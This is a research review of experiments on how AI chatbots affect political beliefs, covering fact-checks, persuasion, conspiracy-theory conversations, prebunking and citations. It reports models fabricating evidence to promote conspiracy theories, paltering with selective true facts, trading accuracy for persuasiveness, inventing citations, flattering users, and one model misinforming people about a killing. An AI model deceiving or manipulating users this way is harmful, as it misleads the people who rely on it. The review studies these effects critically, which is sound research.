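| He and colleagues | GPT-5.1 with search | A live conversation with sources | Trust on a five-point scale |
| Hegemann | A label attributed to AI | A label on a post | Engagement |

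He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbots helped and the 2023 version of ChatGPT did not. Their chatbots could search the web and had instructions for fact-checking, their study used only recent headlines, and participants could talk to the chatbot instead of reading a fixed answer.

The effect of accuracy can be roughly estimated by combining the two experiments. He and colleagues measured how people responded to each kind of verdict, and DeVerna and colleagues recorded how often ChatGPT gave each kind. For the 2023 mix of verdicts, the expected change in trust in true headlines is:

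0.15 × (change after "true") + 0.20 × (change after "false") + 0.65 × (change after "unverifiable")

The figures from He and colleagues' first experiment give a fall in trust of 0.46 points for true headlines and 0.75 points for false ones. Discernment, measured here in trust instead of belief, therefore rises by 0.29 points.

| Verdicts | Gain in discernment, both chatbots | Gain in discernment, chosen chatbot |
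|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| ChatGPT's mix in 2023 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

Poor accuracy would thus remove 83% of the possible gain in the first case and 53% in the second. The results differ mainly because a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines in one experiment and raised it slightly in the other. This difference has a large effect because ChatGPT gave unsure verdicts on 13 of the 20 true headlines.

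Accuracy does not explain everything, because even the 2023 mix should have produced some gain. The form of the question may also have contributed. A five-point scale records a move from "distrust" to "completely distrust", but a yes-or-no question misses it because the person answers "no" both times. This could help explain why correct verdicts on false headlines seemed to have no effect in 2023.

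A fact-check can work without live conversation. The human checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment were short, fixed texts, judged with the same yes-or-no question, and they raised discernment by 18 points. Conversation may still increase the effect, but the experiment by He and colleagues had no group that read the same verdicts without talking to the chatbot. None of the four experiments compared a bare AI verdict with the same verdict plus an explanation, so they don't measure how much an explanation contributes.

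Forcing people to see the checks does not explain the poor result in 2023 either, since the optional version did not help. But making checks optional does limit their benefit, because people leave many unopened. They opened about 54% of ChatGPT's checks. If they had opened the human checks at the same rate, and those checks were typical, the 18-point gain would have shrunk to about 10. The study by He and colleagues let people choose between chatbots but required them to use one, so its results probably overstate what a fact-checking button would achieve.

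The evidence therefore suggests that accuracy is the main difference, especially the ability to confirm true headlines. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to see either old or new models' verdicts on the same headlines, in the same format.

### When professional fact-checkers disagree

Studies often score AI answers against fact-checkers' verdicts, but fact-checkers disagree about many of the posts people ask about. The 64.0% agreement in Renault and colleagues' study comes from an early version of the paper. According to Wack and Warren, a September 2026 revision used 188 posts and three fact-checkers, who agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker almost as often, 57.9% of the time.

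Even a perfect bot would get a mediocre score by this standard. Suppose every post has one correct verdict and two fact-checkers are each right with probability p, which is above one half. If their errors are independent, both are right on p² of the posts. They can also agree by making the same mistake, on at most (1 − p)² of the posts. If they agree 64% of the time, then:

p² ≤ 0.64 ≤ p² + (1 − p)²

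This puts p between about 76% and 80%. A bot that was always right would agree with each fact-checker only that often, and its disagreements would look like errors. At 59.3% agreement, the range drops to 72–77%. Grok's scores should be compared with these ceilings rather than with 100%.

Errors in the answer key also make a good fact-check look less useful. If 20% of the headlines labeled true are actually false, and 20% of those labeled false are actually true, measured discernment is only 60% of real discernment, so a real gain of 20 points would appear as 12. The headline experiments probably have fewer such errors, because their headlines had fairly clear answers. For the same reason, their results may not carry over to the messier posts that people bring to Grok.

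Grok and the writers of a Community Note can disagree about a post and both be right if they are answering different questions. Among posts that Grok rated true but that had a Community Note calling them misleading, Wack and Warren found that 37% of the notes did not dispute the central claim. The writers of those notes objected to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail.

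Fact-checkers could disagree about the claim that immigrants take jobs from Americans, with one rating it false for the workforce as a whole and another rating it mixed because of effects on particular groups. If an experiment accepts only "false" as correct, a participant who becomes less certain after reading the "mixed" verdict will seem to have been misled. Researchers could avoid this by scoring such claims separately and testing whether participants can tell which part is settled and which is disputed.

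## Experiments in which people talk or do research with a chatbot

A fact-check gives a verdict on one claim, but people also use chatbots to learn about or debate a whole topic. In most experiments on these uses, people's beliefs become more accurate when the chatbot argues for what the evidence supports. When experimenters instruct the chatbot to argue for something false, most systems can move people about as far in the wrong direction.

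### Chatbots compared with internet search

The UK AI Security Institute's trials, with 2,858 participants in total, come closest to ordinary fact-finding. In the first, Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 UK residents research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Of these, 584 used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and 563 used a search engine. Before and after the research, everyone rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four topics on a seven-point scale. The two topics each person did not research served as a control, showing how much ratings change just from answering twice.

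Participants rated their agreement with true statements about one point higher than their agreement with false ones. Doing research widened that gap by roughly two fifths, because people believed more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. Chatbot users improved about as much as searchers and took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for searchers.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increase political knowledge as much as internet search does, but their data don't quite establish this. On the scale of their statistical model, research raised discernment by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search added an estimated 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided in advance that differences of up to 0.05 were negligible, but the interval extends well past that in both directions, so chatbot users could have gained a third less than searchers or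 half more.

Doing research also moved people's political opinions in a progressive direction, by similar amounts in the chatbot and search groups. Without the search group, readers could easily have attributed this shift to the chatbots.

In the second trial, 1,711 people used GPT-4o. For some, the researchers told the model to argue for a randomly chosen side of the issue, and for others, to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned, compared with the standard version.

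That result is less reassuring than it seems, because large effects on many individual users could cancel out in the average. A chatbot that argues for a random side will push some users towards the truth and others away from it. One that supports users' existing views helps those who start out right and harms those who start out wrong.

### Information density

Other experiments measure how far people move towards the side the chatbot argues for, so persuasion in opposite directions does not cancel out. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest of these. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the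 model which side to take and gave it one of eight persuasion strategies. They compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

These were opinions about policy, which have no correct answer, but the models supported their arguments with factual claims that can be checked. The researchers identified 466,769 such claims and had a language model with web search rate their accuracy. Its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

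Hackenburg and colleagues define information density as the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. Despite the name, this is a total rather than a rate, so a longer conversation can have a higher density even if the proportion of facts is the same. The average was 5.6 claims per conversation.

Conversations with a higher density of claims tended to be more persuasive. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence persuaded people more than telling it to use stories, moral appeals or any other strategy tested. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Differences in density accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions. But the researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, so other features of the fact-based conversations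 may have contributed.

Training could also make a model more persuasive. In one method, a second model, called a reward model, scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the user received the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Another method was to train the model further (fine-tuning) on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

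| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −10 to −16 points in the most persuasive models |
| Reward model, with open-source models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

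Ten times more computing power in a model's initial training was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion, while tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points.

Changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive options would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Such a conversation would contain 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

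The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive either. It seems more likely that a model that has to produce many facts starts to include wrong ones, and that readers do not notice.

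### A mass of facts as a sign of reliability

In these conversations, the chatbot was less accurate when it made more factual claims, so users who reasonably took many specific facts as a sign that it knew its subject would have been misled. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. Someone who believed everything would have picked up nine or ten false claims per conversation in the first case and about two in the second.

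The number of facts may also be weak evidence that the conclusion is right. If a chatbot can find 25 supporting facts for a false claim as easily as for a true one, the number has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. It should matter instead whether the facts are true and whether the chatbot would have mentioned equally good facts on the other side.

In everyday use, where chatbots normally have no instruction to persuade, detailed answers are not necessarily less accurate. An answer may be longer because the topic is well documented. But users cannot see a chatbot's hidden instructions, so they cannot tell from the detail alone whether it was told to persuade them.

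Facts also helped change voters' views of candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates in a national election. The elections were the 2024 US presidential race, the 2025 Canadian parliamentary election and the 2025 Polish presidential race, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

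More than 2,300 people took part in the US experiment. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the candidate the chatbot favoured by 2 to 3 points out of 100. That is more than political advertising typically achieves, but it does not mean that 2% to 3% of people changed their vote. The chatbots had the most effect on people who initially opposed the candidate. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the Canadian and Polish results were similar. In Massachusetts, the chatbots shifted views of a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than ten points.

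A preference for a candidate cannot be correct or incorrect, so these shifts alone do not show overreliance. Most of the chatbots' supporting claims were accurate, but in all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told both to stick to facts. A voter who trusted both equally would have accepted more false information from the chatbot supporting the right-leaning candidate.

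### Whether beliefs follow the truth or the number of claims

Conspiracy theories allow a better test because most of the popular ones are false. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI substantially reduced belief in these theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they repeated the experiment and changed one feature at a time to find out why it worked.

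Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A model summarized this in a short statement, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it, and rated the statement again. The 1,290 participants in the first experiment initially rated their theories at about 82 on average.

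| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI told to keep replies short | 13.8 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only removing the evidence clearly changed the result, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six points or more. In a second experiment with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after one on an unrelated topic. Most believers did not abandon their theory even after the standard conversation; 23% of those who began above the midpoint finished below it.

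The short replies help separate the effect of the amount of evidence from the effect of its relevance. They cut the number of factual claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation. If each claim added 0.3 points to the effect, as in the policy experiments, the effect should have shrunk by about 2.6 points. Instead, it was 2.7 points larger, and the 95% interval rules out a reduction of more than about 1.5 points. The comparison is loose because the two studies measured different things, but it suggests a few facts that address a person's own reasons can have as much effect as a larger number of facts.

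In these conversations, the AI argued only against the theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

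The table shows how far belief moved on the 100-point scale. All the models were allowed to lie or invent evidence, except the version of GPT-4o told to be accurate.

| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
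| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

With the standard version of GPT-4o, people's views shifted about as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right. With both the standard version and the one without safeguards, people rated the arguments as stronger and said they learned more new information when the AI misled them, so a satisfaction survey would have favoured the misleading AI. In the experiment without safeguards, general trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversation and by 0.37 after the accurate one.

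Across the four experiments, people who already trusted AI moved further in both directions. This supports the proposal that higher trust makes people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Frequent AI users moved less. Political identification made no reliable difference.

The AI was more persuasive in some ways when it argued against a false theory than when it argued for one. When GPT-4o had no safeguards, belief shifted by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against their theory, but in only 7% of those who heard the case for it. After an AI argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would publicly share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. None of the models that argued for theories raised that proportion by more than nine points.

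After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants about the deception and had the AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. This correction lowered belief in the theory to below its starting level. But outside an experiment, a misled user would seldom get an immediate correction of each false claim they had just read.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about 60% less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but hardly affected how well it refuted them. In 15% of conversations, it did not argue for the theory as instructed and often ended up arguing against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. In the rest, its arguments for the theory were weaker. A rough calculation from the reported averages suggests that these weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the 60% reduction. Even without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-5.2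 usually argued against the theory when told to support it, and belief fell by 14 points.

People respond to evidence that seems relevant to their own reasons, but they are poor at judging whether it is true during a conversation. Making more claims can make a chatbot more persuasive, though not always. Accuracy affects persuasion mainly by limiting which claims an honest chatbot can make.

The effect on users then depends on how often the chatbot argues for the correct side. Suppose it is as persuasive as the standard GPT-4o, and its users start out as unsure as these participants. If it argues for the correct side nine times in ten, it moves beliefs about 10 points towards the truth on average (0.9 × 12.9 − 0.1 × 11.9). If it does so only half the time, it moves them half a point.

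### How accurate facts can mislead

The version of GPT-4o told to be accurate still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, partly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice known as paltering. With the standard version, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Checking individual claims is a weak defence against paltering because most of the claims a user looks up will be true.

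A milder version can occur when nobody is trying to mislead. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote in its default style, with a liberal framing or with a conservative framing, but kept to accurate facts in each case. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

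| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

The default summaries left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did. The liberal framing shifted the views of liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues attribute the default result to a bias that GPT-4o acquired in training, but the comparison shows only that the model was more liberal than Wikipedia, which may itself be slanted.

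A difference of 0.1 on a five-point scale is small, and the researchers chose events that few people know about. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that well-known events such as the January 6 Capitol riot would probably have produced no effect (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). A slanted answer may therefore matter more for an obscure ballot measure than for a familiar dispute such as abortion. In these cases, users can trust the facts but may be misled by the impression they create.

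### Election rumours and events that are still unfolding

The conspiracy experiments included many old theories that people had already refuted at length. Less information is available soon after a sudden event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and after the September 2025 assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Some participants discussed their theory with an AI that argued against it. Others read a list of 15 checked facts about the event or chatted with an AI about cats and dogs.

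The conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the chat about pets did among the 472 people with conspiratorial views about the Trump shooting, and by 7.5 points more among 1,042 people with such views about Kirk's death. The effect did not reliably differ by party. Reading the list lowered belief by only about one point more than the chat about pets did.

Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence than it did in conversations about older theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. The conversations lowered belief in conspiracies but did not clearly raise trust in the official account, which explained little at that point. After Kirk's death, when officials had said more, the conversations raised trust in their account by 5 points compared with the chat about pets. Both results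 are roughly what appropriate reliance would produce.

However, the researchers had told the AI to argue against conspiracy theories whatever the evidence. If one of the theories had been true, the same conversation would have pushed people away from it. The AI also made a serious error about a recent event, confidently telling people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding these conversations hardly changed the average effect, but an AI meant to correct false beliefs had still misinformed 34 people.

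Election rumours are easier to prepare for, because similar ones return at each election. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about these rumours on 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Prebunking means giving people the facts before they meet a false claim. Some participants discussed rumours about noncitizen voting or outdated voter rolls with a GPT-4o chatbot, while others read an AI-written article with the same content. A comparison group received material on unrelated topics in the same formats. Everyone then read published articles that promoted the rumours.

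The warnings reduced belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the other material. When 4,385 of the participants answered again after the election, the difference was still 0.20 points. Belief in rumours that the warnings had not covered also fell, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later.

These effects are small, about 3 points out of 100 at first. One reason is that the study was not limited to believers. Democrats started at about 2.5 out of 10, so their scores had little room to fall.

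The warnings also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points, but after the election this effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Trump's victory probably obscured it, because Republicans became much more confident in the count once he had won, a change several times larger than the effect of the warnings.

The article worked about as well as the chatbot against rumours, but only 624 people were assigned to read articles, so the study could have missed a small difference. In other experiments, conversation had a modest advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved policy opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. In *Just the Facts*, a single message tailored to the participant's theory had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

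Together with the weak effect of the 15-fact list, these results suggest that written text works best when it addresses the reader's specific claim or reason. A conversation does this almost automatically because users raise their own objections. A good first answer may provide most of the benefit without a long exchange.

### Free choice and long-term use

Participants in these experiments used a chatbot because researchers recruited them to do so. The researchers also chose the task and usually set a minimum length for the conversation. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in the candidate experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside experiments, voters can ignore a chatbot, and they also hear from other sources that contradict it, as Vargiu and Nai point out.

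People who dislike being contradicted may leave the conversation. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the conversation that challenged their beliefs, 3 quit the one about pets, and nobody quit the fact list. Twice as many people were assigned to the challenging conversation as to the one about pets, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The researchers counted those who left as unchanged, a cautious way to estimate the effect on people who start a conversation. The experiment does not show how many people would start one outside a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same doubt in their 2025 preprint, because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may be the ones people are least willing to have.

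In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), 1,265 participants rated political statements, read other people's views and could then revise their ratings. For some participants, one of the three views they read came from a bot that the researchers had supplied with the correct answer. Participants with the bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 points for those without it.

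Participants then chose whom to follow in the next round, and 70% of those who had a bot followed it at least once. Proma and colleagues take this as a sign that people wanted its information. But each participant had to follow three of six accounts, one of which was the bot, so someone choosing at random would have followed it half the time. The reported figures imply that people followed it in 49% to 60% of rounds, little or no more often than chance.

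The experiments also don't measure the effects of long-term use, in which a person may have hundreds of conversations. Several studies contacted people again after one or two conversations. About a third of the change in candidate support remained after a month, as did 36% to 42% of the change in policy opinions among people who had talked to GPT-4o.

Karell suggests that small slants could add up over that many conversations. Users could also learn from experience which answers to doubt. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade in the conspiracy experiments, but they resisted good arguments as well as bad ones, and they may have been more stubborn before they used a chatbot. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly give people access to a chatbot for several months, let them decide when to use it, and test at intervals whether they accept its right answers more often than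 its wrong ones.

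## Experiments on citations and source checking

In the conversation experiments, people were poor at telling a chatbot's true claims from its false ones. Citations could help, because a user can open the source and see whether it supports the answer. But they can also make an answer look well researched to someone who never opens them. In experiments, citations raise trust slightly, and people seldom use them to check the answer. Showing the relevant passage next to the answer seems to work better.

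### Two ways a citation can work

A citation can work both as a mark of authority and as a means of checking. In the first case, a reader sees a link after a claim about immigration and jobs, assumes that a reputable publication supports it, and believes the claim more. In the second, she opens the link, compares the page with the answer, and becomes more or less confident depending on what she finds.

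Citations could affect trust by signaling authority or by letting people check the answer, and these would produce different results. If citations work mainly as marks of authority, they should raise trust even when nobody opens them, and a broken link should raise it about as much as a working one. People should also accept more answers, whether right or wrong. If citations work mainly through checking, they should change trust only among people who open them, and a bad source should lower it.

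It can be reasonable to trust a citation without opening it. Under Bayes' rule, a link is evidence that an answer is right if right answers have links more often than wrong ones do. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, uncited answers about voting were less often complete than cited ones, so a citation carried some information. It carries less when a system includes a link in every answer or, as Rao and colleagues found, fabricates some of its links.

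Whether citations lead people to accept more or fewer wrong answers depends on how often they check the sources. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 wrong answers, and a user would accept 12 of them without citations. Citations make the answers look better supported, so she would accept 13 if she checked none of them. If she checks one in ten and always notices when a source does not support the answer, she accepts 11.7 on average, slightly fewer than without citations. If she checks one in a hundred, about the rate at which Google users clicked the sources in AI summaries, she accepts 12.9. She would also accept more right answers, so whether citations help her overall depends on how accurate the chatbot is.

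### Identical answers with different features

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments on political material. In March and April 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults answers to nine search queries. Five were policy debates: whether gun control reduces crime, whether universal healthcare improves health, whether immigration takes or creates jobs, whether civilian oversight of the police affects crime, and whether taxing the wealthy more raises revenue. The other four concerned inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults, and the harms of climate change.

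All the answers came from Google's AI Overviews. One group saw the plain text and learned that AI had written it. Another saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result and was told that AI had not created it. The remaining four groups saw the AI version with one added feature:

- References were clickable links to sources.
- Confidence highlighting marked statements in green if Google had found similar content online, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange.
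- The explanation was a short introduction to AI search and its strengths and weaknesses, which participants read at the start.
- Other users' ratings gave the percentage of users who had found the information helpful. The researchers picked these numbers at random, from 65% to 95% for positive ratings and from 5% to 35% for negative ones.

Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7, reversing the rating for bias. Participants also rated, on the same scale, how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

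| Version | Trust compared with plain AI answer | Willingness to share compared with plain AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| References | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Confidence highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Other users' ratings | +0.02 | +0.02 |

These effects are small. References raised trust by about 1.5% of the scale's range. Ordinary search had an even smaller advantage in trust, which was no longer statistically significant when Li and Aral retested it by repeatedly reshuffling people among the groups. Its advantage in sharing was still significant in that test.

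To test whether link quality mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was only 0.02 points lower than in answers with valid links, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the authority route, but few participants could have noticed the change. Including references led to only about one extra click for every three pages, and the researchers left any other links in the answer intact.

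The text of the answer was the same whether its links were good or bad, so this comparison does not test whether references make people believe false answers. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) infers that AI designs "can increase trust in inaccurate and hallucinated information", which the comparison does not show. One of the nine answers offers some direct support for this. Google's answer on fighting inflation included measures for fighting deflation, such as increasing government spending, and cited an article about deflation. References still significantly raised trust in the answer.

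Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but their figures suggest that it did so mainly when answers had only orange highlighting. No answer had only green highlighting, and answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If the two versions appeared about equally often, the overall fall of 0.16 points means that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and that both colours together hardly changed it. The researchers used orange for claims on which they had found conflicting evidence online, so the lower trust may have been justified.

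Other users' ratings had almost no effect on trust on average, but negative ratings lowered it by 0.21 points compared with positive ones, even though the ratings were random. Explanations made no difference on average, but they raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

References raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, and more among Democrats than among Republicans. Of the five policy debates, references significantly raised trust only on civilian oversight of the police, and not on gun control, immigration, taxes or healthcare.

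This could mean that citations do less for political answers, but the results for single topics are too imprecise to show it. With about 800 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.09 points on any one topic only about a third of the time. Even if citations had the same effect on every topic, only about three of the nine topics would reach significance, and three did. A separate test found some evidence that the effect varied by topic, but no evidence that politics was the reason.

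Li and Aral did not measure whether participants believed that immigration takes jobs from citizens, either before or after they read the answer.

### Do citations matter less for political answers?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues found a larger effect in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). They had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions on any subject and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. Some people got relevant citations, found by searching Google for the answer's text, while others got random ones from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over a number showed the web address.

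Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. They estimate that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. A rough calculation from the spread of the ratings gives a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.3, so random citations may have had no effect. The true interval is probably wider, since ten ratings from the same person are not independent.

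The loss of 0.27 points is puzzling. Participants could discover that a citation was random only by hovering over it, and they hovered over citations in about 10% of the answers that had them. When they hovered over random citations, trust averaged 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. That would lower the random-citation group's average by only about 0.06 points. Perhaps the people in that group happened to give lower ratings.

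Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They interpret this as a sign that people check when they already doubt an answer, though seeing the source's address may also have lowered trust. But in the Reuters Institute's survey, people who trusted AI answers said they clicked links more often, and in Li and Aral's experiment, higher trust was associated with slightly more clicks. These findings are compatible if trusting people click more overall but each person clicks most on the answers they doubt.

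In a much smaller experiment, citations made no significant difference to how much people trusted chatbot answers on political subjects. The participants, 66 liberal and conservative Americans, looked at screenshots of answers about abortion, gun laws, immigration and three other divisive subjects. GPT-4o had written the answers from a liberal, moderate or conservative viewpoint, with three citations or none. On a seven-point trust scale, participants rated answers from their own side 0.55 points higher than answers from the opposing side for reliability and competence, and 0.97 points higher for moral qualities such as honesty. They rated moderate answers about as highly as those from their own side.

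The small sample could explain why this experiment seems to contradict the other two. Ding and colleagues' effect of 0.39 points would be about 0.26 on a seven-point scale, and Li and Aral's effect was 0.09. If a person's ratings typically vary by about 1.2 points from one answer to the next, an experiment with this design would need roughly 900 people to detect an effect of 0.09 reliably. This one had 66, so it could easily have missed even an effect of 0.26.

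The topic may also have contributed. The questions asked for opinions, such as whether gun laws should be stricter, which no source can settle. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study trusted answers to political questions 0.31 points more than other answers, possibly because they asked questions in ways that invited replies they agreed with. The researchers did not test whether citations had less effect on the political answers.

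Two features of the design may have further weakened the effect of citations. Participants saw only screenshots and could not open the sources, so the citations could influence them only through the sources' apparent authority. The answers also took sides openly, and readers who reject a partisan answer may reject its sources too.

The three experiments suggest that citations raise trust in political answers slightly, if at all, and that agreement with the reader's views matters several times as much. Researchers could test whether politics weakens the effect of citations by giving people factual answers that suit or embarrass their party, with and without links. They would need several thousand participants if each person saw only one version.

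### Why people still rely on wrong answers when checking is easy

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made checking answers as easy as it is in everyday life. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, with a small bonus for accuracy. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a button for a Google search or visit any other site. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

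Most of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). They were about as likely to check when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Checking depended more on their general trust in chatbots. People with high trust visited fewer outside sites and were more likely to ask the same chatbot for more information, which is a weak check on its own answer.

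Searching helped surprisingly little, as the number of ordinary websites people visited did not predict their accuracy. One likely reason is that Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer.

For example, one question asked which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but many websites credit Asian elephants, from a more famous 2006 study. A participant who searched for confirmation of "elephants" could have found it quickly. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who saw the chatbot's answer first often settled for a single source that agreed with it.

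A voter who checks a contested political claim can make the mistake of stopping at a source that confirms what they want to believe. On whether immigration hurts American workers, for example, they can find support for "yes" at the Center for Immigration Studies and for "no" at the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. Both cite real research, so finding support for an answer is a weaker check than looking for the best evidence against it.

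Participants rarely used the chatbot's citations to check its answers. The chatbot always linked to its sources, but those links accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited. The links may still have made its answers seem more authoritative, but the experiment could not measure this because every answer had them.

People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted AI more than usual, so the tools may not have caused the difference. Careful people may consult them more often.

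The experiment also gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues suggest that it nudges people to side with the chatbot when they are uncertain. But it raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by nearly as much, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to make people more likely to accept answers, right or wrong, and it had no clear effect on accuracy.

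The participants may have been more diligent than ordinary users, since the researchers paid them for accuracy and prompted them to search. People unwilling to install the tracking extension also dropped out. Ordinary users probably check sources less often, as the browsing records suggest.

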